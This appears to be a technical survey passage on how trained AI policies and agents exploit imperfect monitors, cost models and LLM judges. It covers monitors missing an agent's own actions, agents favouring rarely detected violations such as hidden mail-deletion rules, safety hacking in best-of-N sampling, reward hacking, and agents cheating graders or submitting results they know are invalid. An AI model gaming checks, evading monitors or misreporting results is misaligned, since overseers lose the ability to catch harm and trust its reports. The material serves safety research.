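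Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models monitoring coding and tool use missed more risky actions when the action appeared in the model's own previous turn than when a user's message presented it. Developers often test monitors on ready-made examples, which makes the monitors look more reliable than they are when an agent checks its own work in the same conversation. Judging each action in a fresh conversation avoids this problem.

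A test set is more useful if it gives error rates for each style separately. In the example without false alarms, β stays between 3% and 27% if the agent uses only those two styles. Developers could plan for the worse rate and set the measured budget to 0.73, which would keep true violations at or below one per episode for any mix of the two. This limit would be stricter when hedging is rare. At 10% hedging, the agent could commit only 0.77 violations per episode.

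This protection depends on the test set covering every style the agent might adopt, and on the errors being similar within each style. Mohammadi's results show that error rates can vary widely within a single category. The judge that checked every step missed 82% of the faults that added an invented promise to the agent's reply. These faults used only four different sentences. The judge caught one of them every time and the other three only once in 42 attempts combined.

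## Why seeking reward multiplies the violations a cost model misses

Uneven detection of the kind Mohammadi found matters more once an agent seeks reward, because the violations a cost model rarely detects are also the ones it penalises least on average. Training or search that raises reward will then favour those violations, even if the cost model's output for each action stays the same.

### The price of a rarely detected violation

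Suppose an email agent can violate the user's instructions in two ways. It can delete messages directly, which the cost model detects 90% of the time, or create a mail rule that deletes them overnight, which the cost model detects 5% of the time. Each violation does one unit of harm and earns the agent one unit of reward. These numbers are invented, and the results that follow are derived from them rather than measured. The derivation ignores false alarms.

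If the cost model detects a violation with probability p, the expected penalty is λp, so the violation lowers the agent's expected return once the multiplier λ exceeds 1/p. λ must be above 1.11 to deter outright deletions and above 20 to deter the mail rule.

With a budget of 0.1, the multiplier λ never gets near 20. An agent that creates one mail rule per episode has a true cost of 1, ten times the budget, but its measured cost is 0.05, half the budget, so λ falls.

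Longer training doesn't correct this. Suppose each episode offers one opportunity for each violation, λ starts at 2 and the step size is 2. An outright deletion has a net value of 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent avoids it, but the mail rule has a net value of 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.9. Each update lowers λ by 0.1. After nine updates λ is 1.1, so an outright deletion has a positive net value, and the deletions that the cost model detects push λ back up. λ ends up near 1.11, with a mail rule in every episode and an outright deletion in about one episode in 18.

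Outright deletions yield 1.11 units of reward per unit of measured cost, while mail rules yield 20. An agent that maximises reward within a budget of measured cost will therefore use that budget on the violations the cost model detects least.

Correcting the budget for the average missed-violation rate helps little. If developers measured that rate on an agent that committed both violations equally often, they would find that the cost model detects 47.5% of violations and would lower the measured budget to 0.0475, which still allows 0.95 mail rules per episode.

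Holding mail-rule violations to 0.1 per episode would require a measured budget of 0.005 and a λ of 20. With λ at 20, a false-alarm rate of 1% adds an expected penalty of 0.2 to every harmless step. Over 50 steps, that adds up to 10, ten times the reward gained from the violation, so the agent would do better to refuse the task.

### Giving the multiplier the true cost

The multiplier fell in this example because it followed the measured cost. Developers could instead update λ using the cost they find by auditing a sample of runs by hand. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) analyses a similar arrangement for teams of agents in battle games and robot simulators. The policy trains inside a learned model of the environment, using only the costs that model predicts, while the multiplier follows the true cost of episodes in the game or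 simulator itself.

This arrangement tolerates some errors. If the model predicts half the true cost everywhere, the policy update stays the same, because the algorithm standardises costs before using them. The multiplier still responds to the true cost, so if it settles, the policy meets the budget.

Subtracting predicted cost, weighted by a multiplier λ, from the reward fails if the cost model can't tell a violation from a harmless action. In Shmueli and Shperberg's counterexample, a safe action has a reward of 0 and a true cost of 0, an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1, and the budget is zero. The training data never included the harm, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Whatever the value of λ, the safe action is worth 0 and the unsafe one is worth 1 − λ × 0 = 1. The policy therefore always chooses the unsafe action, and λ rises without limit.

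Their guarantee allows for this case. They prove that the average excess over the budget is at most

(rise in λ) / (step size × number of updates)

In the counterexample, with a step size of 0.05, λ rises by 50 over 1,000 updates. The bound is 50/(0.05 × 1,000) = 1, which equals the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget. The bound shrinks to zero only if λ grows more slowly than the number of updates. A multiplier that follows the true cost and keeps rising is at least a visible warning. With the mail rules, the multiplier fell, so there was no such warning.

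In practice their model detected some costs, but it underestimated the true cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two settings for which they give a figure. In one battle game, the multiplier λ reached 0.54 when it followed the true cost and 0.22 when it followed the predicted cost. Average losses were 2.05 and 2.49 units respectively, a small difference given the spread between the three runs of each. Forcing λ higher was also risky, because the agents avoided combat and won no battles when it was fixed at 5.

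Audits could therefore show that the email agent's total harm is too high, but raising the multiplier would not teach the policy to avoid mail rules if the cost model scored them as harmless. The cost model would also have to be trained on the auditors' labels.

### How choosing the lowest estimate creates bias

Choosing the lowest of several noisy cost predictions can underestimate the true cost even when each prediction is right on average. When an agent acts over many steps, most algorithms learn a cost value, which predicts the total future cost of taking an action in a given situation. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that these predictions are too low because training favours the actions with the lowest predicted costs.

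Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 1, and the model is equally likely to predict 0.5 or 1.5 for each. The lower of the two predictions is 0.5 in three cases out of four and 1.5 in the fourth, so it averages 0.75. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction is almost always 0.5.

Gao and colleagues found that two standard algorithms consistently underestimated costs on simulated robots, compared with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Their method, MICE, stores situations in which the agent incurred a cost and raises the predicted cost of similar ones. This brought the estimates close to the true values and reduced violations, with rewards similar to or better than those of competing methods. Adding a fixed amount to the predicted cost instead worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

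The simulators supplied exact costs, so noise entered only through the predictions. If a learned cost model supplied the costs instead, any violation it always missed would never enter the memory. MICE could then correct the bias from choosing low estimates, but it could not correct the missed violations.

### Filtering answers and keeping the best

Selecting answers by reward can also concentrate missed violations, even without any training. Constrained best-of-N sampling, a common way to use extra computing power, generates N answers to the same prompt, discards those that a safety model scores as unsafe, and returns the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. The filter acts like a budget of zero for measured violations. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the term safety hacking for cases in which the returned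 answer passed the filter but is unsafe.

The risk of selecting a violation that the filter missed has two causes. Contamination is the share of accepted answers that are missed violations, or false positives of the filter. Amplification is the further increase in risk from ranking the accepted answers by reward. If the procedure picked an accepted answer at random, the risk would equal the contamination for any N.

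Their toy problem shows how much the two can differ. Of all samples, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass (the missed violations), and the other 60% are unsafe and rejected. Contamination, the unsafe share of the samples that pass, is 1/40, or 2.5%. Safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and missed violations a true reward of 0.2. The reward model's estimates are correct on average for both groups, but their errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for missed violations.

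With N = 1, 2.3% of the trials that returned an answer returned an unsafe one. With N = 8,192, 99.96% did, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. A sample of that size contains about 3,200 safe answers that pass the filter, and the highest score among them is roughly 1.5. It contains only about 80 missed violations, but their scores vary much more, so the highest is roughly 2.6.

The effect depended on the difference in spread. When Wachi and colleagues reduced the spread for missed violations to 0.2, the rate of unsafe answers dropped to zero by N = 32. With a spread of 0.6, the rate reached 70% at N = 8,192. They chose the fivefold difference in spread themselves, so the toy problem demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show that real reward models behave this way.

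### When missed violations win

The mathematics turns on the upper tails of the scores, meaning how often each group of answers scores very highly. For any score t, let S be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let M be the same probability for a missed violation. Then

P(returned answer is unsafe) ≥ (1 − S)^N − (1 − S − M)^N

The first term is the chance that no accepted safe answer scores above t. The second is the chance that neither an accepted safe answer nor a missed violation does. The difference is the chance that at least one missed violation beats every accepted safe answer, with the violation scoring above t and the safe answers not. If no safe answer ever scores above t and 1% of samples are missed violations that do, the bound is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500.

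Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit theorem. Among N samples, the expected number of safe answers above t is NS, and the expected number of missed violations above t is NM. If t can be raised as N grows so that NS shrinks to zero while NM grows without limit, the probability of returning an unsafe answer tends to 1, however rare missed violations are to begin with.

A matching bound limits the risk of selecting a missed violation when safe answers far outnumber missed violations at high scores. If developers expect five safe answers above some score but only 0.01 missed violations, the risk is at most 0.01 + e^(−5), or about 1.7%.

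If reward errors are bell-shaped and true rewards lie in a bounded range, the limit theorem applies whenever the errors are spread even slightly more widely among missed violations than among safe answers. This is less reassuring than earlier work on reward models alone. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied training with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting model. It found that optimisation could go badly wrong if reward errors were heavy-tailed, with extreme values relatively common, but that true quality could still rise if they were light-tailed. The reward models it examined appeared to have light tails. Bell-shaped errors are also light-tailed, so light tails alone don't prevent safety hacking. Whether it occurs depends on whether high scores are more common among missed violations than among safe answers.

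### Why small average errors are not enough

Developers usually report a cost model's average error, which weights each answer by how often the policy produces it. Rare answers hardly affect this average, but best-of-N sampling searches for them.

Wachi and colleagues construct an example with only two possible answers, both of which pass the filter. The unsafe one appears with probability ε and scores slightly higher on the reward model. Best-of-N returns it whenever it appears at least once, which has a probability of

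1 − (1 − ε)^N

Suppose ε is 0.001, the filter's threshold is 0.95, and the reward model's error on the unsafe answer is 0.1. The root-mean-square errors are then only 0.030 for the safety model and 0.003 for the reward model. Yet with 3,000 samples, the probability of returning the unsafe answer is 95%.

A similar problem arises without a safety filter. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the loss from an imperfect reward model can grow with √N times the model's root-mean-square error, because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was under the original policy. For N = 100, a root-mean-square error of 0.03 can lead to an average error as large as 0.3 on the selected answer. A larger N also improves the chance of finding a good answer, so quality may rise before it falls, and developers may not know in advance which N is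 best.

Better filters still help when N is moderate. An unsafe answer can be selected only if it appears among the N samples, so the risk is at most N times the chance that a single sample is a missed violation. If that chance is one in a thousand, the risk with 16 samples is at most 1.6%. Halving the number of missed violations roughly doubles the N that can be used at the same risk.

### The effect in a language model

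Wachi and colleagues tested 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and Beaver, the reward model Dai's team released with Safe RLHF, ranked the rest. Answers counted as unsafe if the HarmBench classifier flagged them.

As N rose from 1 to 256, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. An unsafe answer is returned when no safe answer passes the filter, or when some do but a violation the filter missed outscores them all. The table includes two variations, one with a newer reward model called Skywork and one with ShieldGemma as the filter. The last two columns split the N = 256 figure by cause, with small differences due to rounding.

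| Filter | Reward model | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | No safe answer passed | Outscored safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Generating more answers nearly always supplied a safe alternative, so the first cause became rare. The second cause more than offset this gain with Beaver, making the result less safe, but not with Skywork, where the result became safer. Both reward models ranked the same answers, with the same filter decisions and HarmBench labels, so the reversal must come from the ranking. The score distributions also fit the theory, because missed violations had the heavier upper tail under Beaver and safe answers had it under Skywork.

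The rise with Beaver is modest, reaching about one and a half times the starting rate with 256 times as many answers. It also depends on the HarmBench classifier, which missed some harmful answers and flagged some harmless ones in tests by Eiras and colleagues. If Beaver prefers long, detailed answers and HarmBench wrongly flags those more often, part of the rise would be false alarms. In a separate check that supports the main finding, GPT-5-mini rated the returned answers for both safety and usefulness, and its ratings fell as N grew while Beaver's scores rose.

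Skywork's good result covers only the values of N that the team tested. The ordering could differ further out in the tails, where 256 answers per prompt provide little evidence.

### Limiting how strongly selection can favour an answer

If amplification comes from concentrating on a few high-scoring answers, one remedy is to limit the concentration. Let μ(y) be the probability of answer y among those that pass the filter, and π(y) its probability of being the final choice. Wachi and colleagues measure concentration with

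C = Σ π(y)²/μ(y)

where the sum runs over all accepted answers. C is 1 if the final choice is random, and 100 if the procedure always picks an answer that makes up 1% of the accepted ones. C − 1 is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two distributions. If κ is the contamination, they prove that

|P(final answer is unsafe) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

N doesn't appear in this bound, so a procedure that keeps C fixed can generate any number of answers without weakening the guarantee.

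The guarantee can still be loose. With the toy problem's contamination of 2.5% and C = 2, it allows up to 18% unsafe answers. With contamination of about 9%, as in the language-model experiment, it allows about 38%, more than the 13.4% that unrestricted selection produced there.

To keep C low, Wachi and colleagues adapted a method from Huang and colleagues. Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling (cPes), chooses at random among the accepted answers. It clips extreme scores, subtracts a threshold from each score, sets negative results to zero and chooses each answer with probability proportional to the result. Suppose four accepted answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3. At a strength of 1, the threshold is 2/3 and the probabilities are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. At a strength of 2, the probabilities are 6%, 19%, 31% and 44%. Best-of-N would always pick the answer that scores 3.

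In the toy problem, cPes at a strength of 1 kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N, although the theorem guarantees only that it stays below about 34%. The average true reward stayed near 0.79. Weaker settings behaved more like best-of-N, and at a strength of 0.02 the unsafe share reached 15% for N = 8,192.

Limiting concentration doesn't remove the missed violations that passed the filter. Choosing at random from the accepted answers still returns an unsafe one with probability κ, and if every accepted answer is unsafe, no weighting will help. The limited method also isn't always safer. With Skywork and 256 samples, cPes returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N, because the reward model favoured safe answers and cPes limited its influence.

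*Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the same kind of limit to training over many steps. It penalises the χ² divergence between the new policy and a reference policy, measured on how often each policy visits a situation and takes a given action there. In every environment tested, this gave a higher true reward than limiting only changes to the policy's choice of actions. However, the paper studies errors in a reward and has no learned safety budget.

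### Search that reacts to its own scores

Wachi and colleagues' theorems assume that the procedure draws N independent samples from a fixed policy, then filters and ranks them once. The samples can be whole trajectories, so the theorems would cover an email agent that made 16 complete runs on copies of an inbox and carried out only the best one. They don't cover an agent that reads a score, revises its plan and tries again, or one that chooses among options at each step. Wachi and colleagues suggest, but don't show, that such procedures might amplify missed violations more strongly.

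Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested step-by-step selection on simulated robots. At each decision, a fixed policy proposed N short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator with errors added deliberately scored them for safety and progress. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps, then chose again. They ran each of 60 tasks ten times for every value of N and type of error.

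Across all tasks and the three types of error, the share of runs with a violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% as N rose from 1 to 75. With an accurate simulator, it fell to 4.5%. More search therefore made the robots slightly safer on average, but the errors eliminated about four-fifths of the possible improvement. Violations rose in some groups of tasks, in one from 10% to 18% between N = 30 and N = 75, although Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results.

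Missed violations became more common as the number of options (N) grew. For one type of error, the researchers applied a rule to saved decisions that was much like constrained best-of-N, which discards every option the simulator predicts to be unsafe and picks the one with the best progress score from the rest. Decisions with a missed violation rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

Part of that rise may come from counting more decisions rather than from amplification. With five options, the researchers left out 268 decisions because the simulator predicted that none of the options were safe. With 75 options, every decision had at least one option predicted to be safe, so all were counted. In a dangerous position, generating more options may only produce one that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe. The count also rose under the two other types of error, from 17 to 50 and from 16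 to 42, and the researchers left no decisions out of those counts.

The total number of violations could fall at the same time, because having more options also makes it easier to avoid the violations that the simulator does predict. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be picked, helped modestly. At best, it reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% of runs for one type of error and from 9.8% to 8.2% for another, but no single setting was best throughout.

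*Harmony Harness* (2026) used a search that builds on its own results to look for better versions of a coding agent's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. One version scored 100% on the 30 tasks used for the search, with every program working and every attack blocked, while the original harness had a combined score of 46.7%. The perfect score was an artefact, and in other runs the search repeatedly produced versions that hardcoded the pattern of crashes in those tasks. The paper's remedy is to keep security as a separate objective and judge it on tasks that the search has not used.

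## Which errors of a judge a policy finds first, and how fast

Best-of-N sampling can only select a violation that the judge misses if the policy already produces it, whereas training against the judge makes such violations more common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised a language model against a learned reward model. They used a larger model in place of human raters to score the language model's true quality, which rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

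Later experiments examine which errors a policy exploits and how soon. Most use a judge of correctness as the reward, on single answers and without a budget. Accepting a wrong answer is the counterpart of missing a violation, except that the judge directly rewards the wrong answer. A violation that a cost model misses is merely unpenalised, so training favours it only if it also earns task reward.

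### Exposure

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) with GRPO on mathematics problems. The only reward was an LLM judge's verdict on whether the model's answer matched a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns of such responses and tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first.

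Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The prediction therefore multiplies two rates measured before training:

exposure = responses per step × share that follow the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

This is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses in each training step. In one run with 256 responses per step, the starting policy produced pattern A in 2.13% of its responses and pattern B in 0.59%. The judge accepted A 61% of the time and B 90% of the time. The exposures are

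- A: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3
- B: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

Someone who had tested only the judge would have expected trouble from B. The policy exploited A first.

On its own, the model produced one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one of three starting policies, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. Varying these shares separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how often the judge accepted it.

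The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Exploitation counted as having begun when wrong but accepted answers of one pattern had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests, which happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the acceptance rate multiplied by the starting frequency. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in six runs and the highest starting frequency in two, but in five runs it had neither.

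In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is a large share. Six further runs, including the one with patterns A and B, each used only two patterns, which together replaced 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure would give a different prediction from one of the two rates taken alone. They recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

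A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. The developers of one judge had trained it further to check answers, and the new version was more accurate than the original on the policy's ordinary responses (97.9% against 93.3%). On hard problems, however, the policy exploited the further-trained judge in all three runs and the original in one. The extra training had made the judge more likely to accept some of the empty patterns, which are too rare in ordinary responses to affect an accuracy score.

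### How soon exploitation starts

Higher exposure also meant earlier exploitation. A line fitted to the 12 runs gives

ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure)

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time. For pattern A, the formula predicts step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60. In all six two-pattern runs it began earlier than the central prediction, though always within the range.

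In the main runs, the policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Three control runs without seeded patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even against the most vulnerable judge. If the judge had accepted all 19 natural cases, their combined exposure would have been about 0.03, and the formula would put the start of exploitation at around step 10,000. This is far outside the range of the data, so it is not a forecast, but it shows that 300 steps without exploitation are weak evidence that longer runs would be safe.

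Harmful actions may also be much more common than empty answers. The tool-using agents that Zhang and colleagues tested overstepped their authorisation in 19.2% of trajectories without any special fine-tuning. In a batch of 256 such trajectories, a cost model that missed only 5% of the breaches would fail to flag about 2.5 per step.

Exposure alone doesn't determine when a policy starts exploiting loopholes if the training set-up changes. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 training runs on programming problems whose tests had known loopholes, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited one. Some policies that exploited loopholes more often at the start took longer to reach that step. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of responses per problem and chance all affected the timing. When they used five real runs to predict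 the typical starting step in five more runs of the same set-up, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, had an error of 11.3%.

The two studies are compatible, because Lyu and colleagues kept the training settings fixed. They always used a batch of 256, so their data can't show whether the timing of exploitation depends on the number of rewarded exploits or on their share of the batch. In the programming runs, more responses per problem could make exploitation happen earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit for training to reinforce.

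### Why hard problems matter

Lyu and colleagues observed exploitation only on hard problems, which the model had solved in one or two of eight attempts before training. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven of eight, the policy did not exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

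GRPO's normalisation offers an explanation, because it makes a reward worth more when few responses in the group get one. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response scores

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 64% of responses to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted response scores 1.87 on a hard problem and 0.70 on an easy one, so the same exploit is worth over two and a half times as much on a hard problem. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

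The programming runs support the same conclusion. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier exploitation than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because it groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploits. Orders they chose with the simulator delayed exploitation by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders.

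For an agent, the equivalent of a hard problem is a task it can rarely complete safely. If seven of eight attempts respect the user's limits and fail, while the eighth breaks them and succeeds, the eighth gets the largest possible score in its group when the violation goes undetected.

### After the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it doesn't predict how training ends. In four two-pattern runs, the judge more often accepted the pattern that did not spread first. In three of them, that pattern began to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Once the policy mostly produces a pattern that the judge accepts 69% of the time, an accepted response is no longer unusual, and a pattern accepted 86% of the time has the advantage. The second pattern can take over only if the policy still produces it occasionally at that point. In the fourth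 run, with patterns A and B, B had disappeared by then and A remained.

Frequency therefore matters most at first, and the judge's error rate matters more later. If the same holds for a cost model, its missed-violation rate β could keep rising after the first exploit has spread.

Blocking one pattern delayed exploitation very little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked a single pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited a different one, 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other. In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before.

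Exposure predicted three of those four outcomes. In the fourth run, the judge accepted 30% of responses with the predicted pattern, but it already accepted 26% of all the policy's responses, so producing the pattern hardly improved a response's chance of being accepted. A score that subtracts this baseline accounts for the problem, but it also predicted only three of the four outcomes.

### A version for missed violations

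A similar score for a cost model would have to include task reward. If a violation earns g units of reward and the cost model detects it with probability p, its net value is g − λp. The score is then

episodes per step × share with the violation × (g − λp)

In the earlier email example, with λ at 2, an outright deletion has a net value of −0.8 and a mail rule has a net value of 0.9. Suppose the agent runs 256 episodes per step, deletes messages outright in 5% of them and creates a mail rule in 1%. Deletions then score 12.8 × (−0.8) = −10.2, and mail rules score 2.56 × 0.9 = 2.3. Training would make deletions less common and mail rules more common, even though mail rules started out much rarer.

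This formula extrapolates from the mathematics experiments and leaves out what the agent would have earned by behaving safely. The scores also change during training, and every violation's score rises when λ falls.

### Ordinary mistakes need no seeding

The 14 patterns were conspicuous and rare. Wrong answers that look right are common from the start, and Wang (2026) studies them in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, in 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judges saw the problem and the model's solution but no reference answer.

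The judge's acceptance of answers to held-out problems rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy on those problems rose by at most four points on average in any pairing, and it collapsed under weak judges. The table covers the 0.5-billion model over 150 steps. Judge quality is the chance, before training, that the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one.

| Judge | Judge quality | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Depth of exploitation |
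|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

Depth measures how much the policy has raised the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted 16% of wrong answers before training and 47% in steps 101 to 150. This is a rise of 31 points out of a possible 84, for a depth of 0.37.

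The accepted mistakes were fluent solutions with an ordinary error. Of 220 that Wang classified with the help of a language model, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. The judge accepted many such mistakes from the start, which helps explain why exploitation began within tens of steps without seeding. The 0.5-billion-parameter model initially got about three-quarters of its 64 responses per step wrong, and the Qwen2.5 3B judge accepted roughly a quarter of those, or about 13 wrong answers per step. That number covers every kind of mistake, so it isn't directly comparable with the threshold of 1.92 for a single pattern.

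Accuracy may have stayed flat because the training was too short to teach anything, rather than because of the judge, so Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward explains that model's lack of progress. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy may reflect the short training, although this can't account for the collapse under weak judges.

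The training log could have been misleading, because accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, by as much as 24 points. Wang checked four of these pairings and found that the models had mostly become more consistent. Their random samples had moved closer to the answers that were already most probable, while the accuracy of those answers had barely changed.

### Does a better judge help?

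Policies exploited better judges less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between judge quality and depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge also did better than the smaller one, but across families larger judges were not always better, as the three largest judges in the table show.

It is less clear what determines how fast a policy exploits a judge. Wang compared two pairings chosen in advance and found that exploitation came sooner in the one with the larger gap in ability. The 0.5B policy exploited the 3B judge after about 26 steps, while the 1.5B policy took about 90 steps to exploit the 7B judge. This is contrary to the view that a policy exploits a judge faster when the judge is only slightly more capable.

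This is evidence against the gap between judge and policy being the main cause, but 12 pairings are too few to be sure. The pairings share judges and involve only two policies, so judge quality and the gap tend to rise and fall together. The statistical comparison could not separate their effects on either speed or depth. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the policy is clearly more capable than its judge, as could easily happen with an advanced agent and a small cost model.

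### Features that accompany good work

A judge's preference for a style may be harmless at first if good answers share that style. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a judge that scores answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Knowing the bonus let them track the score with and without it. They tried four features on each of two tasks, instruction following and health questions, with a 4-billion-parameter model writing single responses.

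The model exploited six of the eight bonuses. The score with the bonus kept climbing, while the score without it levelled off or fell. Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

The policy tended to exploit a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature was more closely associated with success in the first 60 steps. This association was measured with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if good answers have the feature more often than bad ones. The policy took 68 and 116 steps to exploit features with ratios of 1.02 and 1.09, and 460 and 478 steps for those with ratios of 0.57 and 0.53. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task reinforces whatever good answers contain, so the policy produces these features more often even without the bonus. Six runs are too few to separate this effect from the effect of how common each feature was at the start, and Wang and colleagues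 think rarity may explain why the policy never exploited two of the bonuses.

Once exploitation started, it grew faster for features the model could produce more easily. When asked directly, the model included the three easier features at least 95% of the time but followed the required format only 66% of the time. Use of the easier features rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the start, and use of the format rose more slowly.

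If the same holds for safety, a cost model's bias towards courteous explanations would be among the first an agent exploits, because these often accompany good work. A reviewer reading one trajectory would find nothing odd about a courteous explanation. In the rubric runs, two monitors that judged responses one step at a time each missed exploitation in three of six cases. An agent that compared early and late responses found it in all six, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average.

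The researchers created these biases deliberately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead studies errors that judges already made on medical and science questions. Training against weak judges raised scores, but a panel of stronger models did not confirm the gains. Using stronger judges reduced the problem substantially but did not eliminate it. Even with stronger judges, answers became more complete but less accurate and less relevant, because the criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

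### Agents that use tools

The evidence on tool-using agents comes mainly from models that have already been trained, and it measures how readily they take shortcuts, not which errors they learn to exploit during training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis and programming. Each task had an honest solution, but the agent could also cheat, for instance by reading information meant for the grader or inventing an intermediate result. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

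DeepSeek-V3 shares R1-Zero's underlying design and initial training, but its later training relied mainly on example answers instead of reinforcement learning. Its exploit rate was 0.6%. The difference between the two models is consistent with reinforcement learning encouraging exploits, but their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the link as an association.

All 13 models also had higher exploitation rates on versions of the tasks that needed more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, and the two Claude models' rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on these harder versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. Hard problems had a similar effect in the mathematics experiments, but GRPO's normalisation can't be the cause here because no training took place.

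Longer chains of tasks also had more exploits. Some of that increase is expected, because Thaman counted each chain as one observation and a longer chain has more chances to cheat. But the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first one where the agent couldn't check its own result against the grader's criteria. Closing off access and tightening the checks cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, with almost no loss of successful runs.

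These models are no longer current, and the rate depends heavily on the tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven more recent agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The two benchmarks use different tasks and definitions, so the gap between them doesn't show that agents have become worse.

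### Exploitation within one episode

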